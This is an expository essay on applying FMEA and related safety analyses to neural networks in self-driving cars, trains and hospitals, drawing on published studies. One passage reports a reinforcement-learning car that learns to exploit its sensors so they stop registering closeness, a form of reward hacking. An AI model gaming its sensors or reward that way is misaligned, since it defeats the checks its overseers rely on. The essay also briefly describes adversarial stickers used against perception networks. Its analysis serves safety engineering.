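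There are also reasons to doubt that a trained network has separable parts. Simon argued that complex things in nature tend to be nearly decomposable because they form out of stable smaller assemblies, without which they would take far too long to arise. Training instead adjusts all the parameters together and ordinarily rewards only the right output, so Simon's argument gives no reason to expect the same structure in a network. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Simon also recognized that a complex system that isn't nearly decomposable might largely escape our understanding, so from the outside it would look much like a system whose structure nobody has found yet.

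Which claim is true affects where research effort should go. If a decomposition exists, better tools could one day restore the missing rows of the end-to-end car's worksheet. But nobody has found one, so an analyst assessing that car now has to enter the network as a single component.

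## Failure modes: can a model's ways of failing be listed?

After entering a neural network on an FMEA worksheet as a single component, the analyst next lists the ways it can fail. For a pump, the analyst can draw on a short standard list and decades of maintenance records. Engineers disagree about whether a neural network needs its own list.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that the existing advice on failure analysis in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, applies unchanged to learned components. The standard calls for analyses such as FMEA. They accepted that a learned component can have faults that ordinary software can't, such as a poor arrangement of layers, a flawed learning algorithm or bad training examples. But they argued that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, and that the failure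 always takes the same form, an incorrect output for some input, as most failures of ordinary software do.

### What a single row leaves out

An FMEA row that lists "wrong output" as the failure mode covers anything the network does wrong, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of error from another.

Suppose a car's detector makes 1,000 errors in a test. In 900 of them it labels a van as a car, which makes no difference to how the car drives. Another 90 are phantom obstacles that cause needless braking, and the last 10 are missed pedestrians. If the FMEA covers all these errors in a single row, that row counts as catastrophic, since severity follows the worst consequence. If retraining then removes 500 of the van errors, the error rate halves and the row looks twice as good, even though the car still misses the same 10 pedestrians.

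With ordinary software, an analyst can often split "wrong output" into specific failure modes by considering what would happen if the program broke each requirement in its specification. A learned component has no complete specification, and Salay and colleagues suspect that nobody could write one for a category such as "pedestrian". Partial specifications are still possible. In their example, a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so a program can reject any detection that is taller. "Reports an impossibly tall pedestrian" would make a good worksheet row because the height limit provides a way to detect the failure, whereas a missed pedestrian leaves nothing in the output to check.

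The same paper gives an example that hardly anyone would think of from the single row. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards or penalises a network for the results of its actions. A car penalised for driving too close to others could learn to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Salay and colleagues trace this to a fault in the reward and conclude that the standard already covers it. That seems right as a matter of definitions, but an analyst would have to think of this failure before tracing it to the reward.

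Researchers have tried several ways of splitting "wrong output" into more useful modes. The lists they produce are quite different in kind. If a car's camera network missed a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, the entries might look like this:

| What the list is made of | Entry for the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|
| One mode for everything | Wrong output |
| Confusions between classes | Pedestrian labelled as road |
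| Guidewords for the output | "No or not": a relevant element of the scene is missing |
| Guidewords for the viewing conditions | Too little light on the object |
| Known weaknesses of networks | Lack of generalization |
| Clusters of errors | One of a group of similar misses in the test images |

### Confusions between classes

*A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (2019), by Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, proposed a finer list of failure modes than the ISO 26262 paper, which Salay and Czarnecki had co-written two years earlier. Its method, Classification FMEA, defines a failure mode as a pair of classes: the object's true class and the class the network assigns to it. With $k$ classes there are $k(k-1)$ possible confusions. The case study used a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, trained on the public Cityscapes image collection.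 The standard Cityscapes benchmark has 19 classes, which gives 342 confusions. Some of these, such as labelling a building as vegetation, are probably harmless, but labelling a pedestrian as road could kill someone.

This list is complete by construction if the network must choose one of a fixed set of classes and every input belongs to one of them. Anyone with labelled images can also obtain the $\alpha$ values for FMEA's criticality number by counting how often each confusion on the list occurs.

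A small trial shows what such counts look like. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They had no suitable railway images, so they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three types of obstacle, and 3 to 9 stood for a clear track. Their network made 12 errors on its 60,000 training images:

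| True content | Network's label | Errors | Effect on a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Clear track | 6 | May hit the obstacle |
| Clear track | Obstacle | 5 | Stops for no reason |
| Obstacle | Wrong type of obstacle | 1 | None, since the train stops anyway |

Splitting the errors this way separates dangerous errors from nuisance errors, which the single row could not do. However, counts from the training images understate the rate of dangerous errors. On 10,000 images it had not trained on, the network missed 52 obstacles, a rate of 0.52%, which is about fifty times the 0.01% rate on the training images.

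A pair of classes doesn't determine how severe an error is, either. A car can safely miss a pedestrian 100 metres away in one video frame, but not one 5 metres away in thirty consecutive frames. The analyst could split each confusion by distance and duration, but three distances and two durations would turn 342 rows into 2,052. A pair also doesn't identify the cause of an error. "Pedestrian labelled as road" covers people at dusk, people half hidden by trees and people in carnival costumes, and each would call for different training images or a different sensor. A mattress on the road has no row of its own if mattresses aren't one of the classes.

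### Guidewords

Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find failures that nobody has recorded yet. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to the flow in each. It then works out what each combination would mean and whether it could do harm. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted this method to vehicles that use machine learning to interpret their sensors. They replaced the flow in a pipe with the information that passes from perception to decision-making.

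They took the eleven classical guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent" because of what had gone wrong in real vehicles. Several of the resulting ten have a documented case:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Case |
|---|---|---|
| More | Several things reported that are not relevant | A system for finding painted taxiway lines also picked up joints in the concrete |
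| As well as | Something reported that is not there | A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Other than | Wrong classification | A Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Late | Something identified too late for safe behaviour | An Uber test car identified Elaine Herzberg 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
| Intermittent | Detection or class changes from image to image | The same car repeatedly reclassified her in the seconds before the crash |

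The last two come from the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Each time the Uber software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of how she had been moving, so its predictions of where she would go were wrong. A list of confusions would miss this, because the harm came from the changes of label combined with a decision made elsewhere in the software, rather than from any single mislabelled image.

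To build a list, the analyst breaks a driving function into the quantities it depends on, applies each guideword to each quantity, and records the hazard, the consequences and the possible causes. Molloy and McDermid did this for a camera-based lane-centring function and several radar-based functions, on motorways, other main roads and city streets. For example, if the lane-centring function outputs the wrong direction for the curve ahead, the car steers out of its lane. The analysis can lead to safety requirements, such as a second type of sensor or a lower speed in bad weather.

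These rows have a definite meaning and often a definite severity, but their causes are much less definite. The lane-centring tables repeatedly list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, alongside a broken camera or bad weather. That entry amounts to the network giving a wrong output, so an analyst who traces a row back to it ends up at the point where Salay and colleagues started.

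Drawing up such tables by hand is also error-prone. One table for automatic emergency braking lists overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead as a cause of braking too early, which annoys the driver. A later table for the same function correctly lists it as a cause of braking too late, which leads to a collision. The first table therefore classifies a potentially fatal failure as a nuisance, even though the effect of overestimating distance is easy to work out.

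Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and fairly reply that similar malfunctions have reached vehicles on public roads. They don't claim completeness, but they hope the industry will build shared hazard lists, as civil aviation has, and extend them when a design has something new. The Airbus A380, for instance, has steerable landing gear, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way.

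An earlier guideword study, *CV-HAZOP* (2015), listed difficult conditions instead of wrong outputs. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guidewords to the things that determine an image, including light sources, the air, the objects and the camera, and produced a checklist of more than 900 hazards for computer vision. They checked which hazards appeared in two popular sets of test images, and found that six programs for estimating depth from paired images did worse where the hazards were present. Engineers can respond to an entry on the checklist by collecting images with that condition, such as low sun or wet roads. But the checklist describes what makes seeing difficult in general, and a particular network may handle low sun well yet fail on images that no person would find hard.

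Developers of driving systems seem well aware that their lists have gaps. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at ten companies and surveyed a hundred more developers. They identified four common needs, including help finding rare and unexpected driving scenarios. They also found that existing test methods mostly offered simple changes to images.

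### Known weaknesses

An analyst can also start from the known weaknesses of neural networks. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) took five from an earlier classification: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. For each, they did a hazard analysis, which covers accidents, and a threat analysis, which covers attacks. They used the example of a camera-based perception network in a car that drives itself at least part of the time.

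They described nine ways an attacker could exploit the weaknesses and rated five as high risk. All five came from a lack of generalization or robustness. In one of them, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network label the vehicle as empty road. They acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

Most of the five weaknesses are closer to faults than to failure modes. Lack of efficiency leads to late outputs, which an observer can see, but lack of explainability leads to no particular output. Pavlitska and colleagues list it as a hazard because it makes other failures harder to find. There is also no agreed set of weaknesses to start from. Pavlitska and colleagues mention several competing classifications, including a technical report from the international standards bodies with six properties that only partly match their five.

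Unlike the other lists, the threat analysis covers deliberate attacks. An analyst normally gives less weight to a failure mode that occurs rarely. But if a strange object on the road confuses a network, an attacker can put one there on purpose, so the object's frequency in ordinary traffic does not indicate the risk.

### Clusters of errors

All of these lists depend on what somebody thought of in advance. Another approach is to run the network, collect its errors and sort them into groups. In an early example, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018, *Fibres of Failure*) trained a network to read the MNIST digits. It read 99.05% of clean test images correctly, but only 40.45% after they flipped a quarter of the pixels in each image at random.

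They pooled the clean and noisy images and made five overlapping selections of 16,000. For each selection they grouped the images in four steps:

1. They sorted the images into overlapping bins, based on such things as the true digit and the probability that the network gave to it.
2. Within each bin, they clustered images that produced similar values inside the network, using 9,472 internal values per image.
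3. They linked any two clusters that had an image in common, which produced a map of the data.
4. They divided the map into regions where the network's error was roughly constant. A region counted as a failure mode if it held at least 15 images and the network's accuracy there was below 99.05%.

This gave 41 failure modes in four of the selections and 37 in the fifth. Some were more specific than a confusion between classes. Three separate groups consisted of fives for which the network favoured eight, but they differed in the other digits it favoured and in its internal values. Classification FMEA would put most of them in one row.

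Carlsson and colleagues also used the groups to correct some of the network's errors. They trained simple classifiers to recognise images in each mode, then replaced the network's answer with the correct digit for that mode. This raised accuracy on 10,000 newly corrupted images from 41% to 60%. Such a group of errors is closer to a pump's failure mode than "lack of robustness" is, because a program can recognise and correct it.

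But the method can only group errors that have already happened. Every failure in this trial came from images the researchers had collected, and nearly all came from one kind of noise they had added. The minimum of 15 images in 16,000 also excludes modes that affect fewer than about 1 image in 1,000, which may be the modes that matter most to a safety analyst. Lowering the minimum would admit rarer modes, but also more groups that arise by chance.

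### An attempt to prove a list complete

Analysts need something like the 5% figure for NASA's amplifiers to show that a list of a neural network's failure modes is complete, or at least to put a limit on what is missing. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) outlines a method proposed by researchers at the University of Bremen, as a step towards calculating how often a driverless freight train would fail to detect an obstacle. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues worked out the details.

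The idea is to divide all the images that a network labels "obstacle" into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing anywhere along the way. If $\Lambda(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, then images $p$ and $p'$ are equivalent when there is a continuous path of images $\gamma$ between them with

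$$\gamma(0) = p, \qquad \gamma(1) = p', \qquad \Lambda(\gamma(t)) = \Lambda(p) \ \text{ for all } t \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

A simple network might take one input, the brightness of a patch of track from 0 to 1, and report an obstacle if the patch is darker than 0.2 or brighter than 0.8. Dark and bright obstacles form separate classes because any gradual change from dark to bright passes through grey, where the network reports no obstacle. A grey rock with a brightness of 0.5 belongs to neither class, so the network would miss it and the train would hit it. The list of classes is complete if every real obstacle falls into one of them.

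The test for completeness runs as follows:

1. From the training images, a program works out the network's equivalence classes.
2. Engineers draw obstacle images at random from a large collection until every class has come up at least once. If a substantial number of images fit no class, they retrain the network on more examples and start again.
3. They suppose that there is one further type of obstacle that the network misses, with a certain probability $p_u$ of coming up in a draw, and calculate how many draws would be enough to find it with high confidence.
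4. They continue drawing up to that number. If no such obstacle has turned up, they conclude, with that level of confidence, that the list is complete.

The calculation is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets a person has to buy to get every card in a set. If class $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws needed to see all $\ell$ classes is

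$$E = \int_0^\infty \Big( 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big) \Big)\, dx.$$

For five equally likely classes, this comes to about 11. If one of the five has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it comes to about 1,000, because nearly all of the total is spent waiting for the rare class.

Peleska and colleagues tried the first step on their digit network. To keep the search manageable, the program linked images through straight-line blends between them. It found five classes: two for the digit 1 and one each for 0, 2 and "clear track". The few misclassified images fell outside these classes. This shows that a program can find such classes in a small network, but the five classes did little to predict the 52 obstacles that the network missed on new images. Peleska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trained network is suitable for a driverless train's sensor system, which an experiment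 with handwritten digits can't establish.

### What sampling can establish

The supposed probability $p_u$ in the third step limits what the test can prove. If the network misses a type of obstacle that makes up a fraction $p$ of the images, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

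$$n \ \geq\ \frac{\ln 20}{p} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Frequency of the missed type | Independent images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If a test with 30,000 images turns up no unlisted types, any missing types therefore probably make up less than 1 in 10,000 of the images, though the list may still be incomplete. This limit is useful because it applies to all the missing types taken together, which gives an analyst a figure for the remainder, like NASA's 5%. In their technical report, Peleska and colleagues add the estimated probability of undiscovered classes to the probability of known dangerous errors, on the cautious assumption that every undiscovered class is dangerous.

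But an engineer can get the same limit without equivalence classes by showing the network 30,000 random obstacle images with known contents and counting how many it misses. Peleska and colleagues object that this count gives no assurance that the images have exercised all the relevant neurons and connections, since images that look different to a person may be nearly the same to the network. Their classes give a check on this, because the test must reach each one. But reaching every known class provides little evidence about obstacles outside those classes, which are the ones the train hits.

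The equivalence classes are also based on the network's answers, while a failure depends on what is in the image. People can label the test images, but nobody has labeled the blends between them. A blend of a 2 and a 7 may not have a true label at all, so it isn't clear where a class of missed obstacles ends.

The random draws are a further difficulty. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a large collection of obstacle images and a way to draw independent samples from it. But the 1,800 or so frames in a one-minute video of a fallen tree are much closer to one sample than to 1,800. A type of obstacle that is missing from the collection also has zero probability of being drawn, however often it occurs on real tracks. If nobody has photographed an overturned caravan on a level crossing, for example, the test can't reveal that the network misses it.

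Peleska and colleagues used invented figures because no collection of real railway obstacles was publicly available when they wrote. They assumed ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 possible combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacle and three of false alarm, giving 330 classes of error in total. They also assumed that missed obstacles and false alarms each occur in 2% of images, so each class has a probability of about 0.00012. Their test requires many batches of images, and they wanted every batch to include all the classes. On these figures, a batch would need about 73,000 independent images to have a 95% chance of including them all.

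### When the output is open-ended

These methods all rely on an output with a simple form. An object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, a track is clear or blocked, and a distance is too large or too small. A language model can produce too many different texts to list. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, a 100-token answer has $10^{500}$ possible versions, while a network with 19 classes can mistake one class for another in 342 ways.

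The main problem is telling unacceptable outputs from acceptable ones. The number of possible texts matters less, since an analyst could group them. For a classifier, the true class determines which outputs are wrong, but a question to a language model usually has many acceptable answers, and the unacceptable ones may look very similar. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common, while one misplaced decimal point in a dose can make either of them lethal.

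Guidewords still work to some extent. For whole systems, Molloy and McDermid mention the prompts "omission", "commission" and "incorrect". With these, an analyst could identify that the hospital's model might leave out a warning, recommend a drug that nobody asked about, or give the wrong dose. Each makes a sensible row, and the analyst could add others for answers that frighten patients or reveal someone else's records. But the analyst can't tell from the form of the output when to stop adding rows, as they could from the number of classes in a classifier.

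An engineer can restore a fixed set of outcomes by having a person or a second model sort every answer into categories such as "safe", "wrong dose", "missing warning" and "other harm". The "other harm" category makes the list complete, and the $3/n$ rule can put a limit on how often that category occurs. The limit holds only for questions like those in the test, and only as far as the sorting is right. If the sorter doesn't recognise a new kind of harm, answers containing it will be filed under "safe".

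## FMEA of the training process instead of the model

An analyst who can't list a network's failure modes can still list the steps that produced it: collecting the images, labelling them, training the network and testing it. Each step has a start, an end and someone responsible for it. FMEA can treat these steps as the items that fail and the network as a black box.

Car manufacturers developed this kind of analysis, called process FMEA, for their production lines. For tightening wheel nuts, the failure mode might be "nut left loose", the cause a worn wrench, the effect a wheel that comes off on the road, and the control a wrench that records the torque on every nut. A team from several departments rates each row of the FMEA table for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

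On a production line, teams can base the occurrence rating on defect counts. The scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* uses defects per million opportunities, so one defect in every three parts counts as 333,000. For a process that hasn't started, APQP4Wind, a quality organisation in the wind-power industry, advises teams to start with what they know from earlier processes and update the scores as they learn more.

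### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) adapted process FMEA to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, and Seifert works at the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They found that several safety standards require a rigorous training process without providing a way to check for one. ISO TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, lists FMEA "at the process level" as a method but gives little guidance.

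They split the making of a model into eleven steps and describe 37 ways in which the steps can go wrong, nearly all with a suggested mitigation. Here is one from each step:

| Step | A listed failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly first |
| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample many scenarios, including rare events |
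| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encrypt the data and control access |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reach the training program | Check the data against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the data | Standardise the cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely | Compare results across subsets of the data |
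| 7. Tune model | Poor settings degrade performance | Search the possible settings systematically |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several |
| 9. Deploy model | The model goes on learning in use and learns something wrong | Switch off learning in use |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent set |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

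Machine learning engineers already know most of these mitigations. Schmitt and colleagues complain that engineers tend to apply them when a model performs worse than expected, and seldom go through them in advance with safety in mind.

### One row of the template

The authors also published a free template. It is an ordinary process FMEA form in which they have adapted and filled in four columns: the pipeline step, the failure mode, its causes, and the best practice that counters them. The team using the template supplies the effects and the scores. One of the rows for step 5 looks like this:

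| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guideword | Missing |
| Failure mode of the model | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values |
| Best practice | Standardise data-cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the larger system | Left to the team |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | Left to the team |

The third heading refers to the model, but the entry beneath it describes a task done badly. The team needs to know what the trained model will do wrong as a result before it can fill in the effect, and the row doesn't include this.

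Suppose a car's laser scanner often gets no distance reading from people in dark coats, because dark cloth reflects little light. If the cleaning program deletes every incomplete record, most pedestrians in dark coats disappear from the training data. Deleting incomplete records is standard procedure, so the team could record that it followed best practice and still have this defect. The trained network may miss people in dark coats, or it may have learned enough from other pedestrians to detect them anyway. The team would have to test the network to find out.

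Some of the other mitigations also don't match their failure modes well. Schmitt and colleagues recommend tuning the model's settings automatically to guard against choosing the wrong learning algorithm, but this would only tune the wrong algorithm, not replace it. Training several kinds of model on the same data and comparing them, as their conference slides suggest, is a better mitigation.

### What changed after the method was in use

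The 2025 paper is conceptual and leaves a proof of concept to later work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds two steps to the pipeline. "Step Zero" is to define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system. The new step 5 is to construct the "ground truth", meaning the labels that training treats as correct, or the reward signal in reinforcement learning.

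The second addition is a separate step for labelling. Its absence from the original eleven steps is surprising, because wrong labels are among the most obvious defects in a training process. A list of pipeline steps can therefore be incomplete too, but engineers can notice a missing step by watching their colleagues work, which is much easier than noticing a missing failure mode in a network.

The follow-up also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection. In 2025 the authors had kept the standard use of these columns, but they turned out to be ambiguous when applied to machine learning.

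The 2026 paper offers applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot as evidence, and now calls the method "proven". Its abstract gives no count of defects found and no comparison with teams that worked without the method. One fairly easy test would be to plant known defects in a training pipeline, such as a batch of swapped labels, and compare how many teams catch with and without the template.

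### Two other worksheets

An earlier paper, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022), analysed the process in which people use a model. It applied a method from radiation oncology to a simplified hospital workflow in which a scanner produces an image, a learned model processes it (for example, by marking possible tumours), physicians interpret the result, and the patient receives treatment.

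Their scales have definite meanings. Occurrence runs from 1, for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases, to 10, for more than 5%. Detection runs from 1, for a chance below 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed, to 10, for a chance above 1 in 5. They scored three causes of a faulty prediction:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
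| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The last row gets a 10 for detection because nobody has yet checked the model's output. In a fault tree of the same workflow, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also overlook it. Mercolli and colleagues would therefore lower the detection score if the hospital made that review reliable. A score of 2, for instance, would reduce the product from 240 to 48 without any change to the model.

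They present the numbers as illustrations and call such scores subjective. The numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. No cause of a faulty output scores above 3 for occurrence, but one step later "faulty ML output" scores 6 as a cause of misinterpretation, even though faulty outputs can't mislead physicians more often than they occur. Still, a hospital could replace the guesses with data by counting how often the model is wrong per hundred patients.

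The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) leaves out scores. It is a table of twelve failure modes, ranging from errors in a single model to problems among groups of AI agents. For each mode, the table lists typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. Drift, for example, can come from new users or new sensors. Rising errors on a fixed set of check cases would reveal it, and the controls include re-evaluating the model.

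Most of these failure modes describe behaviour, and some of their causes go back to training. For example, Pan and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to a mismatch in the objective. Unlike the Torc template, their table connects some process defects to model behaviour, but only in general terms. They don't estimate how likely a given cause is to produce a given failure, and they hold that any claim about reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use.

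### From a controlled process to a reliable model

In Torc's 2025 online presentation *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt summarised the reasoning behind the method as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". FMEA can help with the quality of the process, because pipeline steps are separate, people can list them, and each has a recognisable way of going wrong. The difficulty is in inferring that a quality process will produce a quality model.

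Let $D$ mean that the training process had a defect, and $F$ that the finished model fails on a given input. Then

$$P(F) = P(D)\,P(F \mid D) + P(\text{no } D)\,P(F \mid \text{no } D).$$

Controlling the process reduces $P(D)$. The benefit depends on the two conditional probabilities, and neither appears on the worksheet. Suppose better controls cut the share of training runs with a labelling defect from 10% to 1%, and consider two detectors that both miss 3% of pedestrians when the defect is present:

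| | Misses with the defect | Misses without it | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 3% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.01% |
| Detector 2 | 3% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 0.04% |

The same controls remove 87% of the second detector's misses but only 4% of the first's, even though both teams could have identical worksheets. The first detector's main problem may be that pedestrians are hard to recognise at dusk, which can cause misses even when every step of the process goes right.

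Engineers in a factory know how tight a nut has to be to hold a wheel, so they can predict the effect of a loose one before any car leaves the plant. The equivalent for a network would be a rule for calculating the number of missed pedestrians from the number of wrong labels. At the Torc event, Schmitt explained that severity numbers come down from the FMEA of the whole system and occurrence numbers go up to it. Producing those occurrence numbers requires such a rule. Another speaker suggested using a target of 10 failures per billion hours to calculate what to require of a set of a thousand images, but admitted that the numbers were invented, and nobody has a general formula for this calculation.

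FMEA isn't especially good at capturing long causal chains, even in manufacturing. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which a program inferred causes from FMEA records that were less detailed than those experts listed. According to the paper, the likely reason is that FMEA is meant to give broad coverage.

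### What the scores mean for a training defect

A factory makes thousands of parts, so "how often does this defect occur?" has an obvious meaning. A team may train the network it deploys only once. For a defect such as wrong labels, the team could count at least three different things:

| Count | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Per training run | 1 run in 20 uses the wrong label file | There are too few runs to count |
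| Per training image | 2% of images have a wrong label | The network's error rate may be quite different |
| Per use of the model | The network misses 1 pedestrian in 200 | This measures the failure, whatever its cause |

An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest recommends the last of these. If a model is 94% accurate in validation, its failure rate is about 6%, and the team bases the occurrence rating on that. On Mercolli and colleagues' scale, anything above 5% gets a 10. This rating is sensible for a row about the model's output, but the team can't use it to tell which of the eleven steps to fix.

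A team can estimate the share of images with wrong labels by rechecking a sample, but that share may not show how much harm the errors do. Suppose one set of 100,000 training images has 2,000 wrong labels scattered at random. Another set of the same size has only 20, but they are on its only 20 pictures of wheelchair users. The first defect is a hundred times as common but may do little harm, because correctly labelled images of the same things far outnumber the mistakes. The second could leave the network unable to recognise wheelchair users at all.

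The detection score has a similar problem. A team that rechecks 500 labels chosen at random is almost certain to find at least one of the 2,000 scattered errors, but has less than a 10% chance of finding any of the 20. A team could also take "detection" to mean that a test of the finished network exposes the problem, which would give the same defect a different score.

### The case for controlling the process anyway

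Schmitt and colleagues don't offer the ML FMEA as a complete safety argument, and at the event they repeatedly said it was no "silver bullet". A team still has to do a hazard analysis of the whole system to determine how much rigour each hazard requires, because the FMEA doesn't determine this.

They also claim some practical benefits. Schmitt's favourite is that the template gives machine learning engineers and safety assessors a common vocabulary, since in his experience they often misunderstand each other. The team can also go back through the listed causes after a failure on the road. Pennar, one of the co-authors, gave the example of an analyst who sees a model fail and might simply recommend better training data, when the images were fine and the people labelling them had made a systematic mistake. Another speaker said a process FMEA could also help to catch deliberate mislabelling.

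Pennar's stronger argument was that a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) needs both test results and grounds for trusting the process that produced them. If the people who mislabelled the wheelchair users also labelled the test images, a network that repeats their mistake will be scored as correct. More test images labelled by the same people would only make the wrong result look more certain. A review of the labelling instructions could find the mistake in an afternoon.

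## Effects and causes: can a failure be traced through the network?

To connect a labelling mistake to a missed pedestrian, an analyst has to trace the failure through the network, either forwards from a failed part or backwards from the system failure.

Either way, the effects have to follow from the design, as they do for the cooling system. The system should also be coherent, which roughly means that it never gets better when a part fails.

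### Coherent systems

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the formal definition. Let $x_i$ be 1 if part $i$ has failed and 0 if it works, and let $\Phi(x)$ be 1 if the whole system has failed. The system is coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. Every part matters, so there is some situation in which the failure of part $i$ changes $\Phi$.
2. The system works when all its parts work, and fails when they have all failed.
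3. Further failures never help. If every part that has failed in state $y$ has also failed in state $x$, then $\Phi(x) \geq \Phi(y)$.

The third condition gives minimal cut sets their usual meaning. If $\{A, B\}$ is a cut set of a coherent system, the system fails whenever $A$ and $B$ fail, whatever the other parts do. In a non-coherent system, a further failure might prevent the system from failing. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) gives the example of an engine that would have exploded if a pump had not failed and cut off its fuel.

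Jahanian works through a longer example with a gas pipe. When the pipe leaks ($L$), a detector tells an isolation valve to close. If the valve stays open ($V$), gas collects around the leak, and a nearby ignition source ($I$) may set it off. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it and a relief valve has to open. If the relief valve sticks ($R$), the pipe bursts beside a permanent ignition source. The explosion therefore has two cut sets,

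$$\{L, V, I\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{L, \text{not } V, R\}.$$

In the second one, the explosion can happen only if the isolation valve works. If each failure has a probability of 0.05, the exact probability of an explosion is 0.0025. Many fault tree programs use a formula that never underestimates the probability for a coherent system with independent failures, but here it gives 0.00249. The error is tiny in this case, but Jahanian warns that it may be considerable in a large tree. An engineer can deal with the pipe because the drawing shows which valve is dangerous when it works.

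### Flipped bits and broken cameras

The hardware around a neural network has real component failures, and an analyst can trace their effects at least part of the way. Suppose a chip stores the weight 0.5 as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and electrical noise flips one bit. If it is the last bit, the weight changes by about 0.00000006. If it is the highest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Both results can be calculated exactly from the number format, so the local-effect column of the FMEA worksheet is easy to fill in.

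The effect on the network's output is harder to work out. The chip multiplies the weight by a neuron's value, and if that value is zero for a particular image, even a weight of $10^{38}$ changes nothing. Engineers therefore often cause the fault deliberately and observe what the system does, a method called fault injection.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, combined the two approaches. They began with an ordinary FMEA of a car's front camera, which they divided into the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. They identified 26 failure modes, including scratches, ice and dead pixels. For each, they could say whether the camera would deliver no image or an altered one, and usually what the altered image would look like.

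They had no reference data for rating the risk of each failure, so they simulated the failures and ran trained networks on the damaged images. They tried 130 variations on six object detectors, which they scored by average precision. This measure, with a maximum of 100%, reflects both how many of the cars a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct. Here are some results for three of the detectors:

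| State of the camera | FastBox | DSGN | Disp R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Mild colour fringes left uncorrected | 23% | 58% | 80% |
| No colour filter | Below 10% | About 87% | Did not run |
| Raw sensor pattern left unprocessed | 0% | Did not run | 89% |

DSGN and Disp R-CNN each use a pair of cameras, and the researchers damaged only one of the pair, which may explain some of the two networks' advantage over FastBox. But the two also differ greatly from each other. The same broken part can ruin one network and hardly affect another, and an analyst couldn't predict which would happen from the camera's drawings or a diagram of the network's layers.

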